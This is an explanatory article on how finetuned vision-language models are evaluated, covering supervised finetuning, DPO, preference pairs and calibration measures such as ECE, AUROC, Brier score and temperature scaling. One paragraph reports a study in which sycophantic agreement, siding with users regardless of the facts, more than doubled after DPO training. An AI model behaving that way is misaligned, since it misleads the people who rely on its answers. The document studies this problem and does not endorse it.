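# Calibration and pairwise win rates as measures of finetuned vision-language models

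## What is being compared when a finetuned vision-language model is evaluated?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and writes text in reply. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its training data with a question about how many planes are visible in a photograph, to which the correct answer is four. After the main training run, developers usually finetune a VLM before releasing it, which means they train it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Anyone who proposes a new finetuning method has to show that it beats existing ones.

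That argument often rests on two measures, calibration and the pairwise win rate. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that its answer is right, and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8, such as "four planes", are correct. Papers usually report the average gap between confidence and accuracy as the expected calibration error (ECE). The pairwise win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, under a stated rule for ties. If an image shows four planes and one model answers "four" while the other answers "six", the first model wins if the judge counts the planes.

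Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) claim in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* that cooling-weighted direct preference optimisation (DPO) yields better calibration and higher win rates than either supervised finetuning alone or ordinary DPO. Their method reduces the training signal from bad answers that the model already gives very low probability. The models they compare share an architecture but differ in their loss, the quantity that training minimises, so most of what follows is about losses.

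### From pixels to a sentence

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical VLM into a visual encoder, a connection module and a language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the most common kind of encoder. It cuts the image into small squares of, say, 16 by 16 pixels, flattens each square into a list of numbers and maps that list to a vector. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then mixes information across the squares, so that the vector for a wingtip also reflects the fuselage next to it. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens.

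The connection module converts these into vectors of the size the language model takes as input. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, this module is a small two-layer network that also merges each 2 by 2 block of visual features into a single token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model then processes the image more or less as unusual text in front of the question.

It writes the reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image and everything so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

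$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}, v)$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $v$ stands for the visual tokens (the question counts as part of the preceding text). After "There are", the model might assign probability 0.7 to "four", 0.15 to "five" and 0.1 to "six". A program either always takes the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random drawing, the same model can answer "four" on one run and "six" on the next.

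These are probabilities of strings, not of facts. "There are four planes" and "Four planes are visible" make the same claim, so its probability is split between them, and a long answer has a tiny probability even if it is true.

### Supervised finetuning

Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a model to assign higher probability to the good answers in its training data. The loss for each example is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the tokens in the good answer. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the token "four", that token adds about 0.36 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it would add about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss.

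The SFT loss includes no wrong answers, so "six" loses probability only because "four" gains some and the total must stay at one. A harmless rewording of the good answer loses probability in the same way, because SFT doesn't distinguish different wording from a false answer. Preference training is meant to add the missing contrast between good and bad answers.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

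A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt. A person or another AI model marks one as preferred and the other as rejected. Wadhawan and colleagues made 30,000 pairs by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, edit known good answers, changing only the part that matters. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" is paired with "There are six planes visible in the image". They kept the rest the same because, in preference training, models readily pick up on length and style. If the rejected answer had been a long sentence about seven planes with bright white trails, the model could have learned to be brief without learning anything about counting.

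To turn such pairs into a loss one needs a theory of where preferences come from. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference in scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The model is too simple to represent a population that tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

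Before 2023 the standard recipe was reinforcement learning from human feedback: train a separate reward model to predict the scores, then train the language model by trial and error to earn a high reward. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. For any reward, they showed, one can write down the model that best trades reward against drift: it is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled so that the total is one. Read backwards, the formula gives the reward in terms of the two models. It is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the answer's new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt,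 so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here, $x$ is the prompt (the image and the question), $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. An answer has probability $p_\theta$ under the model being trained and $p_{\text{ref}}$ under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began. The fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability, and its logarithm, $h$, is the answer's log-ratio. The loss falls as the winner's log-ratio rises relative to the loser's. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on text-only models of up to 6 billion parameters. The formula stays the same for VLMs, with the image added to the prompt.

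At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "four" and halves that of "six", the gap between the log-ratios becomes about 1.39, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops to about 0.63. If instead "four" falls to half its old probability and "six" to an eighth, the gap is again 1.39 and the loss is the same. Because the DPO loss depends only on this gap, a model can reduce the loss while making the good answer less likely than before. The lost probability moves to other answers, and the loss does not constrain which ones.

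The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model near its reference. For the modelled chance of preferring the winner to reach 0.88, the gap must be 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only 2 when $\beta$ is 1, so with a large $\beta$ the training signal fades while the model is still close to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues explain that, in the older method, this restraint kept the model in the region where the reward was accurate and stopped it from collapsing on to a few high-reward answers.

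### On-policy and off-policy pairs

The source of the two answers matters a good deal. In reinforcement learning, data are on-policy if the current model produced them and off-policy otherwise. For VLMs, Yang and colleagues use a looser test, counting an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some very small probability. Most earlier VLM papers had paid little attention to whether answers were on-policy. Yang and colleagues sort the existing ways of building pairs by how dataset builders obtained the errors.

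- Some plant an error in a correct answer, as the planes pair does. The trouble is that the model might never have made that error, so lowering its probability changes little.
- Others let the model answer, then have a person or a stronger model correct the mistakes. The corrected text becomes the winner, and it is often off-policy.
- A few let the model write both answers and have a stronger model pick the better one. Both are on-policy, but both may be wrong ("six" against "seven").

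Self-written pairs did best on tests of hallucination, the term for text that contradicts the image. Yang and colleagues explain this with an argument about DPO. If a winner has a probability of $10^{-60}$ under the reference and training raises it to $10^{-40}$, the model will still, in practice, never write that answer. But its log-ratio is now about 46, and with $\beta = 0.1$ and the loser unchanged, the training signal from this pair has shrunk to about a fiftieth of its initial strength. They conclude that DPO can never learn a strictly off-policy winner. That is strictly true only in the limit of zero probability, which a real network never reaches, but the problem remains in practice. Their remedy is a short round of SFT on the corrected answers before DPO, so that the new reference gives those answers a non-negligible probability. With the same 4,800 training examples, a 13-billion-parameter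 VLM did better with this step than with DPO alone.

Text-only work supports the same conclusion. In *CroCo* (2026), training a language model on preference pairs written by another model improved it by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all, whereas training on pairs from its own outputs brought wins in 10 of 14 settings. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies an iterative version of DPO that draws new pairs from the current model after each update, while plain DPO uses a fixed set.

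Zhang and colleagues recommend on-policy losers, but for their main captioning experiments they had GPT-4o write slightly altered versions of the winning captions. Those are off-policy by the reinforcement-learning definition, but they may well count as on-policy by the looser test, since a VLM might write a caption with one wrong detail.

### Base, SFT and DPO models

A base model is usually finetuned with SFT and then with DPO, and each stage starts from the weights of the one before. The SFT model is also the reference model for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues chose it because it had generated the answers in their preference pairs. When no such model is available, they first train a reference model on the preferred answers. Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, follows the usual sequence. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists SFT and then DPO, with the visual encoder frozen during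 both stages.

Developers no longer treat DPO as the natural last step, though. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) has a preference stage with a DPO loss after SFT, then several rounds of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-VL went from SFT to distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) to reinforcement learning, and its report names no DPO phase. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) applies DPO after reinforcement learning, without image data, although the model accepts images.

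The SFT-only and plain DPO models still make sense as experimental controls. Comparing a new method with the SFT-only model shows whether preference training added anything, and comparing it with plain DPO shows whether the new ingredient did. Both comparisons are necessary because plain DPO does not reliably improve on SFT. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, Zhang and colleagues report 84.9% for their starting model, 86.2% after SFT and 84.9% for DPO, so a new method could beat that DPO model and still score lower than the SFT-only model.

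The "base" model may also have been finetuned already. Wadhawan and colleagues start from the "Instruct" releases of several VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL, which their developers had already finetuned. Judging by the recipe in Qwen2.5-VL's technical report, the "SFT" baseline built on it had already undergone preference training. The comparison is still fair because every model in it shares that history, but it does not test SFT against DPO starting from a model that has had neither.

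### What "alignment quality" means for a VLM

Papers on finetuning tend to use the word "alignment" without defining it. *DA-DPO* (2026), which deals with hallucination in multimodal models, describes the goal as behaviour consistent with human intentions. For a model that answers questions about images, alignment quality can be defined more specifically as the degree to which the model gives answers that people want and that are true to the image, and admits uncertainty where the image does not determine the answer.

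An answer that people want is not necessarily a good one, because people can want to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that in the text-only model OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), the rate of sycophantic agreement (roughly, siding with the user regardless of the facts) more than doubled after the DPO stage. A true answer can also be unhelpful, as when someone asks about planes and gets a correct remark about the colour of the sky. A good answer also conveys uncertainty. If a cloud hides what might be a fifth plane, "Four, and possibly one more behind the cloud" is a better answer than "five", even if five later proves correct.

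## What does calibration measure in a model that answers in text?

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration formally as a condition on every level of confidence $p$:

$$P(\text{the answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \qquad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so "four planes" at a confidence of 0.8 can't be well or badly calibrated by itself. Calibration also depends on the questions, so a VLM that is calibrated on holiday photographs may be far too confident about X-rays.

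### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so few answers in a test share exactly the same value. Guo and colleagues therefore sort the answers into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point or bar per bin. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may come from only a few answers.

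The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by weighting the gap in each bin by that bin's share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\big|$$

There are $M$ bins and $n$ answers in total. Bin $m$ holds $n_m$ answers, of which a share $\text{acc}_m$ is right, and their average confidence is $\text{conf}_m$. Suppose that a VLM answers 100 questions and its confidence takes only three values:

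| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.040 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.18. Because the formula uses absolute values, the ECE doesn't show that this model is overconfident in the first two rows and underconfident in the third. Its average confidence is 0.81 and its accuracy is 0.71, so on average it is overconfident by only 0.10. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.25 here. The choice of bins affects both the ECE and the maximum calibration error.

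### What a low ECE leaves out

A model can have a perfect ECE while answering no better than chance. The text-only study *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question. It is right a quarter of the time, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero.

A report that gives accuracy and ECE can still overlook discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. Replacing every confidence value for the model in the table with 0.71, its overall accuracy, puts all the answers into one bin where confidence equals accuracy and lowers the ECE from 0.18 to zero. This doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check, because every answer now has the same confidence.

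The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The model in the table scores about 0.48, slightly worse than chance, because its least confident answers are its most accurate. If it gave every answer the same confidence of 0.71, it would score exactly 0.5.

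AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it can't detect bad calibration. A model with a confidence of 0.99 in each of its 71 right answers and 0.98 in each of its 29 wrong ones would have an AUROC of 1 but a ten-bin ECE of about 0.28.

The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If answers with the same confidence form a group, the score splits into two parts:

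$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2 = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2 + \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)$$

The first part of the Brier score measures miscalibration. The second part is small when each group consists almost entirely of right answers or almost entirely of wrong ones. For the model in the table, the parts are 0.040 and 0.206, for a total score of 0.246 (lower is better). The constant confidence of 0.71 removes the first part but leaves the second at 0.206, because the three groups had nearly the same accuracy. Only a more informative confidence or a more accurate model could lower the second part, so a better Brier score does not by itself show better calibration. Developers can also train on the Brier score, as *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) does for VLMs that state their confidence.

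All of these measures look only at the confidence in the answer the model chose. When the possible answers form a fixed list of $K$ options, class-wise ECE also checks the others. For each option $j$, an evaluator bins all the questions by the probability that the model gives to $j$, and compares this with how often $j$ is right:

$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_{jm}}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}_{jm}-\text{conf}_{jm}\,\big|$$

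Here $\text{conf}_{jm}$ is the average probability of option $j$ in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}_{jm}$ is the share of the $n_{jm}$ questions in that bin whose right answer is $j$. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to its chosen option and is right 60% of the time, but puts the remaining 0.4 on option D whenever D isn't its choice. Its ordinary ECE is zero, but its class-wise ECE is not unless D is right in 40% of those cases. Class-wise ECE has no obvious counterpart for free captions, which have no fixed list of options.

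### Temperature scaling

Much miscalibration is easy to repair after training. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_k$ by the same positive number $T$ before that step:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose $T$ on a separate set of questions with known answers, taking the value that gives those answers the highest likelihood. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Suppose a VLM gives "four" a probability of 0.7, "five" 0.15, "six" 0.1 and "seven" 0.05. At $T = 2$ these become 0.47, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.13. Dividing by a positive number and applying the exponential function both preserve order, so the top-ranked token and the accuracy don't change.

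Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on networks that classify images or documents and generate no text. It reduced the ECE of one ResNet, a standard image classifier, from 16.5% to 1.3% on a 100-class dataset. A more flexible method, which multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix, raised the same network's ECE to 25.5%, probably because it had too many numbers to fit on a small set of examples. Mattei and Loureiro later proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

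If a new loss halves the ECE of a DPO baseline, temperature scaling might have done the same for the baseline by fitting one number, with no further training. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a study of image classifiers, reports results both with and without temperature scaling, because a general tendency to over- or underconfidence can hide other differences between models. A gain that remains after scaling both models is better evidence for the new loss. Temperature scaling helps much less with discrimination. On yes/no questions, it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

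A program that always takes the most likely token writes the same answer at any temperature, but temperature affects the text if the program draws tokens at random. At $T = 2$, the model above would start with "four" 47% of the time instead of 70%. Mattei and Loureiro note that people mostly use temperature in language models for this purpose, setting it by hand to vary the output. Temperature is also guaranteed to preserve the order of probabilities only for the next token, so the most probable complete answer can change with the temperature.

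### Where the confidence comes from

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the largest serves as its confidence. A VLM assigns probabilities to tokens, and therefore to strings, so an evaluator has to construct a confidence in the answer. There are at least five common ways to do so. The invented values in the right-hand column illustrate how one answer can have five different confidences.

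| Kind of confidence | How an evaluator obtains it | For the answer "four" |
|---|---|---|
| Option probability | Offer lettered options and rescale the probabilities of the letters so that they sum to 1 | 0.75 |
| Average token probability | Average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and take the exponential | 0.90 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a percentage | 0.95 |
| Self-check | Ask "Is this answer correct?" and take the probability of "yes" | 0.80 |
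| Agreement | Draw ten answers and take the share of the most common one | 0.70 |

**Option probability** is closest to the classifier case. Xiao, Hou and colleagues divide the probability of the chosen letter by the total probability of all the option letters. If A has 0.60 and B, C and D together have 0.20, the confidence in A is 0.75. This calculation ignores the remaining 0.20, which belongs to replies that don't start with one of these letters. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large text-only models were very well calibrated in this format. One token expresses the whole answer, so its wording can't vary.

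**Average token probability** is meant for longer answers. Multiplying the token probabilities makes long answers look doubtful. For example, twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12. Averaging the logarithms removes this effect of length, but it also reduces the influence of the one word that matters. A caption with nineteen tokens at 0.98 and a plane count at 0.2 averages just over 0.90, about the same as a caption whose tokens are all at 0.9. Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, also consider the minimum token probability, which would be 0.2 for the first caption.

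Petryk and colleagues used the average to choose which of two similar pictures a caption describes. A finetuned captioning model scored 27% on this test with the average, up from 10% with the matching score it had learned in pretraining. The result depends only on which pairing scores higher, so it is evidence of discrimination but not of calibration.

**Stated confidence** can be measured without access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't reveal. But it can be uninformative. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small VLMs on degraded images. Token probability detected errors with an AUROC of up to 0.99, while the same model's stated confidence was no better than chance. By contrast, the paper cites a 2023 finding that stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities in models finetuned with reinforcement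 learning from human feedback.

Developers can train a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy, but a match does not show how the model arrived at the number. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examined two Qwen3-VL models before and after such training. ECE fell after training, but scores for how closely the stated confidence followed the reasoning behind the answer did not improve. These scores were weakest for the part of the reasoning that concerns the image. For instance, a model that often fails on geometry questions could learn to state low confidence on all of them, whether or not it has read the diagram correctly.

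*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines stated confidence with token probabilities. It takes the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0." in the stated number and uses them to weight the midpoint of each digit's range. If 9 has a probability of 0.6 and 8 has 0.4, the confidence is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.85 = 0.91$. This gives a finer measure than the single digit the model writes.

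**A self-check** puts the model's own answer back into the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer being correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, these probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples and less so without them. One difficulty was that the text-only models tended to rate their own answers as plausible.

**Agreement** among a model's answers comes closest to giving the probability of an answer's meaning, whatever its wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw many answers to each question and use another language model to reduce each one to a short canonical form, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In their text-only tests, base models that answered in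 a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated in this sense without being trained for it. Next-token calibration means that tokens given a probability of 0.7 come next 70% of the time, and a model can have either kind of calibration without the other.

Using the share of sampled answers that agree as a measure of confidence has several weaknesses. With ten samples, it can only change in steps of 0.1. A model that misreads the image the same way every time gets a confidence of 1 despite its mistake. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, since near zero all ten answers are the same and every confidence is 1. This measure is also called "self-consistency", but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses that term for the average stated confidence among the samples that gave the majority answer, which can be far from the share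 that agreed.

### What counts as a right answer

All these measures require knowing which answers were right. That is simple to determine for "How many planes are there?", but "Describe this image" has many acceptable captions, so an evaluator has to adopt a rule for telling them from bad ones.

The easiest rule to apply compares a caption's words with those of reference captions. Petryk and colleagues used such a rule to produce training labels. For a picture of a dog, the references continued "a dog" with "sleeping", "asleep" or "laying", so the rule counted "standing" as an error. They point out that it would also count "resting" as an error, although "resting" is true. They could tolerate some noise in training labels, but in a calibration test the same rule would make a model look overconfident, because it would count some of the model's confident, true captions as wrong.

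ROUGE and BLEU, two older scoring methods, count the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), which covers text-only tasks, found that the two methods disagree substantially with each other and with AI models acting as judges. An evaluator could even choose a correctness rule that ranks a favoured kind of confidence higher.

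Such errors can bias an evaluation as well as add noise. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), also text-only, proves that this bias arises whenever the errors of the correctness rule and the confidence depend on a common factor, and it identifies answer length as one. For example, a rule may tend to mark long answers wrong because they contain many words that the reference lacks. If confidence is the product of token probabilities, it is also low for long answers, so AUROC rises even though the confidence reflects only length. The paper recommends model judges, which it found more robust and closer to human judgements, but their verdicts vary with the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt.

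A caption raises a further problem because it usually contains several claims. If a VLM writes ten claims per caption and each is independently right 95% of the time, only about 60% of its captions are free of errors. A confidence of 0.95 is then perfectly calibrated for single claims but 35 percentage points too high for whole captions. Either unit is valid, so a calibration figure for captions can't be interpreted without knowing which one the evaluator used. Petryk and colleagues avoided part of the problem in one experiment by checking only words for objects on a fixed list, for which human annotations existed. This check leaves out actions, positions and numbers.

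### How reasoning changes the result

The choice between kinds of confidence can reverse a conclusion about calibration. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested four VLMs with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The models were Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. All the questions involved images, and they came from four datasets:

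- Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming the breed of a cat or dog)
- OK-VQA (questions that require outside knowledge)
- MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions shown as images)
- MathVista (visual mathematics)

An appendix gives the ECE, with ten bins, for three kinds of confidence. Answer probability is the product of the token probabilities in the final answer, which on MMMU-Pro-Vision is just the option letter. The self-check uses the probability of "yes" divided by that of "yes" and "no" together, and agreement uses ten samples. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the values without and with reasoning were:

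| Dataset | Answer probability | Self-check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.061 → 0.170 | 0.198 → 0.260 | 0.143 → 0.103 |
| OK-VQA | 0.199 → 0.270 | 0.330 → 0.382 | 0.227 → 0.217 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.485 → 0.525 | 0.528 → 0.384 | 0.528 → 0.336 |
| MathVista | 0.214 → 0.224 | 0.326 → 0.233 | 0.242 → 0.135 |

Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, reasoning worsened the ECE of answer probability in 13 and improved the ECE of agreement in all 16. It improved the ECE of the self-check in 10, but worsened it for every model on OK-VQA. Answer probability was the best calibrated of the three in 13 combinations without reasoning, and agreement was the best calibrated in 13 with reasoning. Some changes are too small to mean much, such as 0.214 to 0.224, but others are large, such as the rise from 0.047 to 0.200 in the ECE of answer probability for InternVL3-9B on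 MathVista.

Welch and colleagues attribute the effect to the text the model has already written. In one of their examples, the right answer is 2 inches, but the reasoning gradually settles on 3. By the time the model writes its final answer, "3" has a high probability only because it is the obvious continuation of the text.

They tested this explanation by masking every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputing the probability of the same answer. They then calculated a ranking score, which is 1 if confidence orders right and wrong answers perfectly and 0 if the order is random. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on OK-VQA, masking the answer raised the score from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence for the explanation on OK-VQA, where the answer is a short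 phrase and easy to find in the text. The MathVista results are harder to interpret because random masking did considerable damage there.

Agreement may avoid the problem because each of the ten samples has its own reasoning, and an unclear image can lead different samples to different answers. Without reasoning, the samples seem to agree too often. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's majority answer was right 38.5% of the time, and an ECE of 0.528 is possible only if the samples agreed far more often than that.

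The same experiments also show that calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, reasoning improved this model's ECE of agreement from 0.143 to 0.103, while its ranking score fell from 0.525 to 0.264. The confidence values came closer to accuracy on average but became worse at identifying errors. Welch and colleagues use ranking scores as their main measure and report ECE in the appendix.

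These results don't compare SFT with DPO, since each pair comes from one model under two prompts. But if a new finetuning method makes a VLM write longer explanations before it answers, the longer explanations may make its answer probabilities less well calibrated, regardless of how the loss changed the model's knowledge. A fair comparison of the two methods would keep the answer format the same or report agreement alongside calibration.

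### Other meanings of "calibrated"

Some finetuning methods are called "calibrated" but make no claim about confidence. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. In the paper's text-only experiments, plain DPO pushed the log-ratio of preferred responses below zero. Cal-DPO adds two squared penalties that pull this log-ratio towards $1/(2\beta)$ and that of rejected responses towards $-1/(2\beta)$. "Calibrated" here means that the log-ratios, which serve as the model's implicit rewards, are on the same scale as the true rewards. The paper distinguishes this from agreement between confidence and correctness.

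With $\beta = 0.1$ the targets are 5 and −5, so the winner should become about 150 times as likely as it was under the reference model. A long caption with a tiny probability can increase that much, but the one-word answer "four" can't if the reference model already gives it a probability of 0.7, since no probability can exceed 1.

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, use the word in yet another sense, and with images. Their VLM writes several candidate sentences for an image, and each sentence $s$ receives a reward that mixes two scores:

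$$R(s) = \lambda\,R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)\,R_T(s)$$

The text score $R_T$ is the probability that the VLM gives to the sentence. This score can be high for a fluent sentence that ignores the image, so Zhou and colleagues correct it with $R_I$, a measure of how well the sentence fits the image. They call this correction calibration. $R_I$ comes from CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text. The responses with the highest and lowest total rewards become the winner and loser of a preference pair, which is then used for DPO training.

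After three rounds, the share of captions that mentioned objects not in the image fell from 48.8% to 21.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM. Zhou and colleagues evaluated the method with hallucination rates like this one and general benchmark scores, neither of which involves the model's confidence in its answers.

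## Does preference training make calibration worse than supervised finetuning does?

Preference training often makes calibration worse than supervised finetuning (SFT) does in text-only models. DPO tends to raise a model's confidence without a matching rise in accuracy, partly because of the form of its loss. Very few studies have measured the calibration of the same VLM after SFT and after DPO, so the evidence for a similar effect in VLMs comes mainly from theory and text-only experiments.

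### What the two losses fit

Suppose a training set contains many blurred photographs of planes that look alike to the model. The right answer is "four" for 70% of them and "five" for the rest. The average SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "four" a probability of 0.7 and "five" 0.3, so SFT pushes the model's confidence towards its accuracy. This works only while the model can't tell the photographs apart. After many passes over a small dataset, it can memorise each answer, and its confidence is then a poor guide to its accuracy on new images.

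DPO fits the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another, and a preferred answer need not be right. Even with a judge who cares only about truth, the fitted number differs from the model's own probability for the answer. To fit a preference of 70%, the gap between the two log-ratios must be

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx \frac{0.85}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ this is about 8.5. If the reference model found the two answers equally likely, the trained model is about 4,800 times as likely to write the winner as the loser. If these were the only possible answers, the winner's probability would be 0.9998, compared with exactly 0.7 for $\beta = 1$.

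Preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, which adds to the problem. If a dataset held ten votes on a pair, seven of them for the same answer, the loss would be lowest at a modelled preference of 70%. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. It is 0.31 when $\beta$ times the gap is 1, 0.05 at 3, and 0.007 at 5. The training signal weakens as the margin grows, but no finite margin minimizes the loss.

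Xiao, Hou and colleagues call the outcome preference collapse, meaning that the model favours the winner over the loser more strongly than the share of people who prefer the winner would justify. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where an aligned model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. They infer the carry-over from the overconfidence of aligned models and do not test it separately.

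### The squeezing effect

A second explanation concerns what happens when training lowers a probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call it the squeezing effect. Take a model that chooses among three options with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and suppose training pushes down the third. A gradient step of size 1 lowers the third option's logit by one minus its probability and raises each other logit by that option's own probability:

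| Option | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.71 |
| Second | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.26 |
| Third (pushed down) | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.03 |

The last column is each probability multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, then rescaled so that the total is one. The second option loses probability although nothing penalised it, because its logit rose by less than the first option's.

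The effect is stronger when the penalised option was already unlikely. Starting from 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, the same step gives about 0.73, 0.26 and 0.002, so the first option gains 0.07, nearly all of it from the second. If training instead penalises the first option in the table, which is a likely one, the probabilities become about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, and both of the others gain. This is one reason why on-policy losers, which the model might really write, tend to do less damage than off-policy ones.

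For a single choice of this kind, Ren and Sutherland prove that the penalised option loses probability and that the most likely of the other options gains it. For the remaining options, they describe only a tendency for likely ones to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, which is stronger if the distribution was already peaked. A real DPO update is less predictable because it also raises the probability of the preferred response, and each token changes the context for the next.

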